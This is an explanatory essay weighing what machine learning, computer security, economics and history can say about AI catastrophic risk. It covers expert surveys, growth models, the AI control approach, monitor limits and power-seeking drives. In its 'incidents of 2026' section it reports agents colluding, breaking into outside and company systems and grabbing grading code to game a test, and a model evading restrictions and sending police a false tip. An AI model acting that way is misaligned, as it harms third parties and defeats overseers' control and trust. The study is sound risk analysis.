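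Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction biases a survey's result. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London heard "a very different story" when it instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. These results can be reconciled, because a person can worry most about misinformation, which is already here, and still think extinction has a 5 per cent chance. The open question shows what worries researchers most but doesn't measure how likely they think any outcome is.

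A larger problem is that the 5 per cent is an answer to the whole question. To give it, respondents had to take a view on everything from containment to how governments would respond, and machine learning research covers only some of this. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors. Using the figure means deferring to the respondents on the whole question, so a reader who wants to go piece by piece should set it aside to avoid counting the same opinions twice.

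Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the reasons behind such estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

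| Statement | Share who agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AI that is better at science than the best scientists | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
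| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers and the academics hardly differ over self-preservation, but they differ enormously over the off switch. That is a question about containment, which a normal machine learning career doesn't prepare a person to answer. So part of the apparent disagreement within machine learning may be about a subject outside the field. This is only a suggestion, because Field's sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship with which he was affiliated.

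Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas. About 63 per cent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents knew such ideas least well, and Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining the concepts. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Either way, most of these experts had not studied instrumental convergence closely enough for their answers to count as an informed judgement of it. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less about the harder parts of ordinary machine learning.

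### What researchers can establish about a model's aims

The five-part argument assigns power-seeking aims to decision theory, but only machine learning researchers can examine an actual system to see what it is aiming at, and they cannot yet do this well. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's statement in *Human Compatible* (2019) that researchers were only beginning to learn how to analyse even the simplest real decision-making systems, and says their ability to do so has probably not improved much since.

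The best public test of what these fields can establish comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had claimed that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that their aims differ from those their developers intended. METR examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought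 the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's reasoning implies that if Anthropic's models are safe mostly because they are weak, then stronger evidence for the capability claim makes their present safety record less reassuring. It would therefore be a mistake to rate capability as "likely" and dangerous aims as "no sign so far", then combine the two as if they were independent findings.

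Researchers might escape this dependence if they could read a model's aims directly from its internal workings, as interpretability research tries to do. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team is moving away from fully explaining neural networks, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence.

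### The verdict on capability

Machine learning researchers lean towards the view that machines will eventually outperform people at most tasks. In one survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51 per cent said that AI research would inevitably lead to systems on a par with people at most tasks, while 24 per cent disagreed. The survey did not ask them when this would happen. Researchers in the field have repeatedly been surprised by how soon advances came, and the dates they forecast change with the wording of the question. They have reached no verdict on whether the resulting systems would have dangerous aims, because those best placed to investigate say that their tools are not good enough.

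Opinion within the field is also moving. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that capabilities will run ahead of people's ability to understand or control the systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd". These people see unreleased models, so they have evidence that academics lack. But they chose to speak, and a signed statement leaves out colleagues who disagree. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A person could favour that policy at almost any probability of catastrophe. *AI Researchers' Views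 on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found in 25 interviews that researchers remain divided over how far AI could speed up its own development.

The wording of Grace's questions limits the scope of the forecasts. Respondents forecast what would be feasible, while the capability claim is about what developers will build. They assumed that no war or other disaster would interrupt science, and they left out work for which being human is an advantage. This exclusion matters little for jurors, but it may also cover judges, legislators and heads of government, who are among the most powerful people. An AI that could do every task in the survey might still need to persuade, deceive or bypass them.

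### How security researchers think

Safety engineers mostly prepare for accidents, while security specialists prepare for opponents. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), the security researchers Ross Anderson and Roger Needham write that ordinary engineers program Murphy's computer, which goes wrong at random, but security engineers have to imagine one that goes wrong in the subtlest way at the worst possible moment.

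Computer security assumes an adversary who studies the defence and then changes tactics. Reactor engineers calculate that if three barriers each fail one time in a hundred, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. That calculation does not hold against an intruder, who will use whatever getting past one barrier revealed about the others. The failures are then no longer independent, and the true figure could be far higher. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against people who try to trick language models into breaking their rules. Most of the defences had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got through most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

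Security researchers also assume that a single flaw is enough. Anderson illustrated this in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) with a model along the following lines. Suppose a large program contains a million flaws, each so obscure that finding it takes a billion hours of testing on average. Someone testing the whole program will come across some flaw or other about once every thousand hours:

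1,000,000 flaws × 1/1,000,000,000 per hour = 1 flaw per 1,000 hours

An attacker who works 1,000 hours, part-time over a year, can expect to find one flaw. A defender with ten million hours of testing can expect to find and fix about 10,000. But those are only 1 per cent of the total, so despite doing ten thousand times as much work, the defender has only about a 1 per cent chance of having fixed the attacker's flaw. The model assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, which is too pessimistic, because defenders fix the easy ones first and attackers tend to look for those too.

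Security researchers therefore treat an untested defence as unsafe. When the US government wanted a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, it published 15 candidate designs and invited cryptographers around the world to break them. It picked a winner after about two years. Nobody had proved the winner secure, but many skilled people had tried hard to break it and failed, which is about the best evidence available in this field.

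### Who has to prove what

In most sciences, the person who claims that an effect exists has to show that it does. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares this rule to a court's exclusion of hearsay. The rule keeps out a great deal of error, but it is slow. Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet in 1896, about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus formed. Under such a rule, a danger may go officially unrecognized for decades after some members of a field have seen it.

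Security researchers put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe. If a model has passed every test but nobody knows how to read its aims, a machine learning researcher could therefore report no good evidence of danger and a security researcher no good evidence of safety, both correctly. Anyone comparing conclusions across fields has to check where each field places the burden of proof, or they will mistake a difference in professional habits for a disagreement about AI.

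The right habit for AI depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If wrongly trusting a system could end in catastrophe, the security habit seems the more sensible one. But applied literally, it would rule out nearly all software, since almost none has survived a determined attack by experts. In practice, security specialists accept flawed systems, but they limit what each part can reach, watch for intruders and restore from backups when something goes wrong.

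### The incidents of 2026

Containment failure was long a matter for thought experiments, until AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also built on the work of others to get into OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed the evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code.

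Anthropic reported milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and Anthropic did not detect and report it until two months later.

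These events show that containment can fail at two of the best-resourced AI companies, and that people can believe a barrier exists when it doesn't. The delay in Philadelphia also matters, because a defence that relies on detection and recovery works only if someone notices in time.

These incidents are much weaker evidence of how often containment fails. Companies run vast numbers of evaluations, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many passed without incident. The OpenAI agents were also being tested on their ability to break into systems, so a break-in was less of a departure from their task than it would have been for an agent booking flights. People also regained control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training its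 models, which means the company was still able to pause it.

### From human attackers to AI systems

Security researchers developed their methods against criminals, spies and teenage hackers, but there is a good case that those methods carry over to AI. Anderson's arithmetic applies even if the attacker is neither human nor malicious. The agents that broke into Hugging Face appear to have been optimizing for a better score, and in searching hard for one they found the gaps in the barriers much as a burglar would have. Security specialists also know how to deal with insiders, such as a bank employee who might abuse legitimate access, and an AI agent working inside a company is in a similar position.

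Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues have already applied methods from computer security to AI models. *AI Control* (2023) examines how a company could safely use a capable model that was trying to sabotage its work. In their experiments, a strong model wrote code, a weaker, trusted model checked it, and a red team (people who play the attacker) decided how the strong model would behave. The method assumes the worst about the strong model's aims, so it does not depend on knowing them, which is a considerable advantage while nobody can determine them reliably.

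The case against is that defenders have come to rely, often without saying so, on human attackers being few, getting tired and fearing prison. Hundreds of copies of one model can work together without rest, and the threat of prosecution does not deter them. A defender might also use an AI model to write the security software or watch the logs, and that model could miss an attack, or help with it, if it shares the weaknesses or aims of the model being contained.

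Other differences favour the defender, but old security habits could lead people to overlook them. An AI company can put many copies of a suspect model in situations that tempt it to misbehave and observe what they do, which a bank cannot do with a suspicious employee. The company can also wipe a model's memory, or inspect its internal activity as Lindsey's team does. These advantages may shrink if models learn to recognise tests. The same habits could also lead people to mistake a precaution for a forecast. Security researchers assume a hostile insider to set a standard for the defence, without having found that the insider is hostile. Someone could misread "we must assume that it will try to escape" as "it will probably try to escape".

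On balance, computer security's methods seem to transfer to AI better than its judgment of how well they work. Its ways of finding flaws apply to any opponent, but its confidence that ordinary precautions are usually enough comes from experience with human opponents.

### The verdict on containment

Security researchers can support the claim that nobody should rely on technical barriers to contain a highly capable system that is trying to get out and has wide access and plenty of time. This claim assumes the system's capability and aims, so it does not show that containment will fail. Containment also depends on access. A model on a computer with no network connection and no users is fairly easy to contain, but it has almost no practical use.

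The range of opinion is harder to report for security than for machine learning, because nobody seems to have surveyed security researchers about containing AI on a scale close to that of Grace's work. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* covers national security leaders rather than security researchers, and it closed before the incidents of 2026. The 35 per cent of Field's respondents who thought that people can always turn AI off were machine learning specialists. Readers have to infer the security field's view from its methods and results, which are at least a better guide than a poll to what a field knows.

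Computer security gets excellent feedback on ordinary intrusions, since a broken defence usually comes to light sooner or later. A bank that loses money to a thief repairs the hole and is safer the next year, and security researchers learned most of what they know this way. That requires surviving the breach, which researchers take for granted. An AI catastrophe is by definition a loss that people cannot repair, so breach and repair could improve the barriers only through lesser failures, such as those of 2026.

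Security researchers also rely on components that they think no attacker can break, and cryptography was among those they trusted most. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

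## Economics and the history of technology on growth, spread and adjustment

How dangerous AI systems are depends partly on how many people use them and how much access those users give them. In the five-part argument, economics covers the claim that firms and governments will adopt the systems quickly and for important work, and the history of technology covers the claim that laws and institutions will not adapt before the harm is irreversible. Economists seldom study the spread of dangerous systems directly. They forecast growth and productivity, which rise when a technology does a lot of useful work, so their forecasts are indirect evidence of how much use they expect.

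### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024, is the best-known case for expecting little. Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which gives a simple rule for small changes:

productivity gain = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of growth that remains after counting extra workers and extra machines. Acemoglu took about 20 per cent of work in the US economy to be exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of that within ten years. This makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments with AI writing and customer service tools had found average savings of about 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost of such tasks, so the saving on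 the whole task is about 14.5 per cent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.145 ≈ 0.007

Productivity therefore rises by about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which would be hard to detect in national statistics.

In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the difference to those inputs. For example, if 60 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI, half of those are worth automating and the saving is 24 per cent, the formula multiplies the three figures to give a gain of 7.2 per cent over a decade. The formula comes from economic theory, but the share of exposed tasks is a judgement about what AI can do. Acemoglu took his figure for that share from a study of what language models could do in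 2023.

The formula also becomes inaccurate when the changes are large. If AI halved the cost of everything, the formula would give a gain of 50 per cent, but the economy could make twice as much, a gain of 100 per cent. And the formula counts only savings on work people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* describes four channels by which AI could raise productivity, and making existing tasks cheaper is only one of them.

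So far the US data look more like Acemoglu's forecast than like those of his critics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff study published in November, found that AI's effect on productivity still appears small, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in that quarter, but part of that growth was spending on data centres and chips, which counts as output whether or not the AI raises productivity.

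Company executives expect more from the next few years. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, yet on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three, or almost 0.5 per cent a year. That is about seven times Acemoglu's rate. The two measures differ, however, since the executives were probably thinking of output per worker, and those who have seen no gain so far may simply be optimistic.

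### When growth accelerates

A second group of models assumes that AI can replace human labour generally. In an ordinary economy, each added machine brings a smaller gain because there are only so many people to work with the machines. If machines can do every task, including building more machines, this limit disappears and output grows in proportion to the stock of machines.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out how fast such an economy would grow. Once machines do everything, the growth rate settles at

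(*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η* = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

Here *A* is what a unit of machinery produces in a year, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *δ* is how fast machines wear out, and *η* is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to saving now and consuming more later. The result is growth of 18 per cent a year, against about 2 per cent in a scenario where firms automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. This figure depends heavily on *A*, and would be 8 per cent if a unit of machinery produced 0.30 a year instead of 0.50. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three, before the last task is automated.

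Growth can speed up further if machines also produce new ideas, including ideas for better AI. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show this with an equation in which better technology speeds up the discovery of still better technology. In its simplest form, technology *A* (a different quantity from Korinek and Suh's *A*) improves at the rate *A*^(1+*φ*), where *φ* is the strength of the feedback. For any *φ* above zero, technology becomes infinite at a definite date:

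years until infinity = 1 / (*φ* × initial growth rate)

If growth starts at 2 per cent, that date is 50 years away when *φ* is 1 and 100 years away when *φ* is 0.5. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then. It still shows that a modest growth rate today is compatible with explosive growth later.

### Weak links

Most economists who doubt that growth will become explosive expect that people will still have to do some tasks, and that these will limit what the other tasks can contribute. A restaurant with unlimited ingredients and one cook can still serve only as many meals as the cook can make. How much this limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

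Suppose that people do all the tasks in an economy, that the tasks are equally important, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the value Korinek and Suh use. Machines then take over half the tasks and do them in unlimited quantity. If the remaining workers carry on as before, output only doubles. If all the displaced workers join them, it quadruples. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, output rises tenfold if the displaced workers stay idle and a hundredfold if they move to the remaining tasks. So a few human tasks can prevent explosive growth, but because output could still rise a hundredfold, forecasts of low growth also depend on automation arriving gradually.

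Agriculture is a real example of the same mechanism. Machines made food cheap, but people did not want to eat proportionally more, so farming's share of the economy shrank and spending moved to things machines could not yet do. William Baumol described this pattern, known as cost disease, in 1967. Computing is another example. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarises an argument by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that computing power has grown about 100-million-fold while economic growth has stayed near 2 per cent.

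Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built weak links into a model of the whole US economy and ran it with two rates of machine improvement. In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across private business since 1950, and growth rises slowly to 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the fast version, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Part of the history behind the model is shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic.

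In the slow version, growth also follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never manage the last 3 per cent. Someone watching only the growth statistics could not tell the two cases apart until knowing was of little use.

### Where the disagreement comes from

| Source | What machines do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5 per cent of tasks within ten years | Productivity rises by an extra 0.07 points a year |
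| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | Improve as they have in private business since 1950 | Growth of 2.5 per cent by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | Improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry | Growth of nearly 10 per cent by 2040 |
| Korinek and Suh, ordinary scenario | Take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Growth of about 2 per cent |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Every task within 5 or 20 years | Growth of 18 per cent |

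The largest differences in the table come from the economists' assumptions about what machines will be able to do. Jones and Tonetti, for example, got both of their results from the same equations. Korinek and Suh took their 5 and 20 years from a remark by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, so the timing of the most dramatic growth forecast in economics comes from machine learning. Critics of the low forecasts also object mainly to the timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones will consider.

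The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that this explains the whole dispute, which he says is "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and reached a different conclusion. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, forecasters and members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. This let the researchers separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects.

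On average the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 14 per cent. In that scenario AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, robots can help in any home or factory, and years of research can be done in months or days. The economists' median forecast for growth by 2050 was 2.5 per cent overall, and only 3.5 per cent if progress was rapid. AI specialists forecast 5.3 per cent under the same rapid scenario.

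Karger and colleagues broke down the spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about which AI scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the spread, and disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario accounted for 16.1 per cent. The rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

These results conflict with the models less than they seem to. In the rapid scenario machines beat people at most tasks, but not all. Growth in Korinek and Suh's model can take off before machines do everything, but it lasts only if automation stays ahead of the growing stock of machines. Otherwise the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck again. If tasks are weak links, growth depends almost entirely on which tasks are left to people, and the survey did not settle that. The scenarios also described what AI could do but left respondents to judge how quickly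 firms would use it. Assumptions about what AI can do seem to explain most of the gap between a forecast of 0.07 points and one of 18 per cent. Assumptions about how easily tasks replace one another and how fast firms reorganise explain much of the gap between 2 per cent and 7 per cent, and economists have evidence on both.

The survey is better evidence of considered views than the quick polls of machine learning researchers, because respondents spent about eight hours on it and wrote out their reasons. But Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts to recruit 121 economists and AI specialists, and only two of the economists were among those invited as especially well known.

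Other surveys cover less but point the same way. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, in which 54 per cent expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists see little risk of a recession soon and think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next one. For now, many economists are studying AI as an investment boom that might end in losses for investors.

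### The verdict on use

Economists mostly expect AI to spread widely and raise growth modestly over the next decade or two. They are much less sure how very capable AI would affect growth. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist in Karger's survey gave a range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth by 2050, and a few models give much higher figures. A conditional claim has wider support than any forecast: if machines could do every task and firms were free to use them, growth would be much faster than anything on record until some fixed input such as land or minerals ran short.

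Low growth does not imply slow adoption or safety. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, points out that overall growth can stagnate while AI transforms large parts of the economy. A government could hand its cyber defences to AI without any visible effect on national output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects AI to add only modestly to growth for now, but argues that the weak links that slow its benefits may speed up its risks. A chain that is only as strong as its weakest link is easy to break, and an AI that excels only at software could be enough to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

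In Korinek and Suh's model, a household owns all the machines, rents them to firms and receives the income, and the machines have no aims and never take anything. Such a model can describe how an economy would use highly capable AI that stays under control, but it cannot represent AI that acts against its owners. Some economists in Karger's survey did mention existential risk, as one of several things that might reduce growth.

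### Electricity in the factory

The economists in that survey had to explain why they expected very capable AI but only modest economic growth. They most often answered that new technologies take decades to change an economy, and they gave electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. Their forecasts therefore rest partly on the history of technology.

The economic historian Paul David described the slow spread of electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, published in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then rose sharply.

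The delay came mostly from the need to redesign factories around the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of overhead shafts and belts, and every machine had to stand near a shaft. Owners who bought electric motors at first used them to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheap single-storey buildings and switch off one without stopping the rest. That required new factories and engineers who knew how to design them, and owners whose steam plants still worked had little reason to scrap them.

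### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this kind of history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will keep control of AI and that its effects will unfold over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish the invention of methods, the development of products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve very fast while adoption stays slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or cautious professionals hold it back. Society would then have time to respond with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and liability law.

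If they are right, AI will not spread quickly through important work and institutions will have decades to adjust, which would undermine two claims in the five-part argument. Their account also fits a pattern in the forecasting record, where people underestimated how well AI would do on tests but correctly expected little effect on output and jobs.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI may spread faster than earlier technologies. A company that bought computers in the 1980s also needed technicians, special software and staff training, and electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. A sufficiently capable AI could do such work itself, so it might start fitting itself into a firm's systems the day after the firm signs a contract. Alexander gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge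 work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and a 25 per cent chance that less than three years will. He thinks regulation is the strongest reason to expect a longer wait.

Alexander also expects AI to go from matching most knowledge workers to surpassing the top human experts in about four years, which is less than his median wait for adoption. The second kind of system would therefore exist before offices had finished adopting the first, and Narayanan and Kapoor's decades of adjustment would be spent on outdated technology.

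Slow adoption also does not protect against a system that does harm before anyone adopts it. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face while the company that made them was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people contained that incident with ordinary security work, and that a system with few users and little access can do only limited damage. Whether that holds for much more capable systems depends on how well people can contain them, and the history of electricity is not evidence about that.

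### How fast AI is spreading

By some measures, generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, estimated that about 40 per cent of working-age Americans were using it by August 2024, less than two years after the launch of ChatGPT. The internet had reached about 20 per cent two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer had reached about the same share after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology. They also point out that a computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a browser can try a chatbot.

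More recent figures support both sides. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms use AI, but that the executives they surveyed use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 per cent use it daily. Fortune reported in December that only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures. Most businesses are very small, which may explain much of the difference from the 69 per cent that Yotzov and colleagues found. Carollo and colleagues also describe adoption as growing rapidly, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

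AI has therefore reached many people quickly but has taken over little of their work. This resembles early electrification, when factory owners used electric motors to turn their old shafts. But the first years of a much faster change would look the same, so the figures do not yet support one view over the other.

### Sudden jumps

A technology can improve suddenly even if people adopt it slowly. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of machine learning researchers, studied how often such sudden improvements have happened. Its researchers searched trends in measures such as ship size, travel speed and explosive power for inventions that broke sharply with earlier progress. They expressed each jump in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a record had been improving by one unit a year and an invention raised it by 150 units at once, that was a jump of 150 years.

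They found ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The most extreme was the atomic bomb, which Lewis's explosives experts would have missed. It increased the energy per kilogram of explosive by an amount equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. Such events are rare, and probably rarer than the study suggests, because the researchers looked where people suspected a jump. But they are too common to rule one out by saying that technology always advances gradually.

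A jump on one measure may also change very little. The steamship *Great Eastern*, another of the ten, was so much larger than its predecessors that shipbuilders took about 40 years to exceed it. It lost money as a passenger ship, partly because few ports could handle it, and was later used to lay telegraph cables. The atomic bomb, by contrast, changed world politics within weeks. Anyone assessing whether a sudden advance in AI would be dangerous has to ask whether it would need new infrastructure before it could have much effect.

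### Choosing the comparison

Suppose AI becomes able to do nearly all office work in 2030. Any estimate of when it will do half of that work depends almost entirely on the comparison chosen. If AI spreads like electricity in factories, the date would be about 2070, because it took about 40 years from Edison's power station for motors to supply half of factory power. If it spreads like the personal computer, which Alexander estimates took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, the date would be about 2050. But a system that can do nearly all office work might be more like a new employee than a new machine, and a firm can train an employee in months, so the date might be 2031.

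Averaging the three would not help, because someone still has to decide which comparisons to include and how to weight them. A broader sample avoids some of this arbitrariness. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. These findings are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only that AI is a technology. They don't account for the main reason to expect AI to be different, which is that it may be able to help install itself, as none of the 15 could.

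Choosing a historical comparison for AI is partly a question for historians. They can explain why factories took 40 years to switch from steam to electricity, which David attributed to old buildings, working steam engines and a shortage of engineers who understood electric power. Whether AI faces similar obstacles depends on what it can do, which is a question for machine learning, and on what it costs firms to reorganise around it, which is a question for economics. The choice is therefore what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, one that needs expertise from more than one field. A historian or computer scientist who decides whether AI is like electricity using only their own field's expertise is trespassing.

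Few historians have made either announcement. Most of the people who apply history to AI are not historians. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, the researchers at AI Impacts study AI forecasting, and Alexander trained as a psychiatrist. Historians' best work was about other subjects, and judged by how much attention they have given the question, the field has barely begun to study it.

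### The verdict on adjustment

Historians of technology can show that societies usually adapt to dangerous inventions, but that they usually do so late. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. In the early 1920s about 24 Americans died for every 100 million miles driven, and a century later the figure was a little over one. Better roads, safer cars, licensing and emergency medicine all contributed, and people developed each by studying past crashes.

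That record supports the claim that laws and institutions tend to adjust late, but it is little evidence that they will lag until the harm is irreversible. Car crashes killed people a few at a time, so there was always time to improve. Lawmakers can move faster when a danger is obvious. The United States passed a law to control atomic energy in 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs, but the treaty to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons did not open for signature until 1968.

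Opinion about AI ranges from Narayanan and Kapoor's decades of manageable change to Alexander's few years, and nobody seems to have surveyed historians on the question. Historians' evidence also has two limits that matter more for AI than for most of their work. In every case they have studied, people decided whether and how to adopt the technology, which had no part in the decision. Humanity also survived every case, because otherwise nobody would be left to study it. Historians would therefore find a long record of recovery even if catastrophes that end the record were possible and had not happened yet.

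## Decision theory on whether capable systems would seek power

The five-part argument claims that some capable AI systems, unlike the machines in most economic models, will have aims, and that those aims will give them reason to gain power and resist correction. Researchers cannot yet read a system's aims reliably from its inner workings, so decision theorists try to work out what a system would have reason to do whatever its aims were.

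### Different aims, similar means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody counteracts them. He thought almost all such systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and try to acquire resources.

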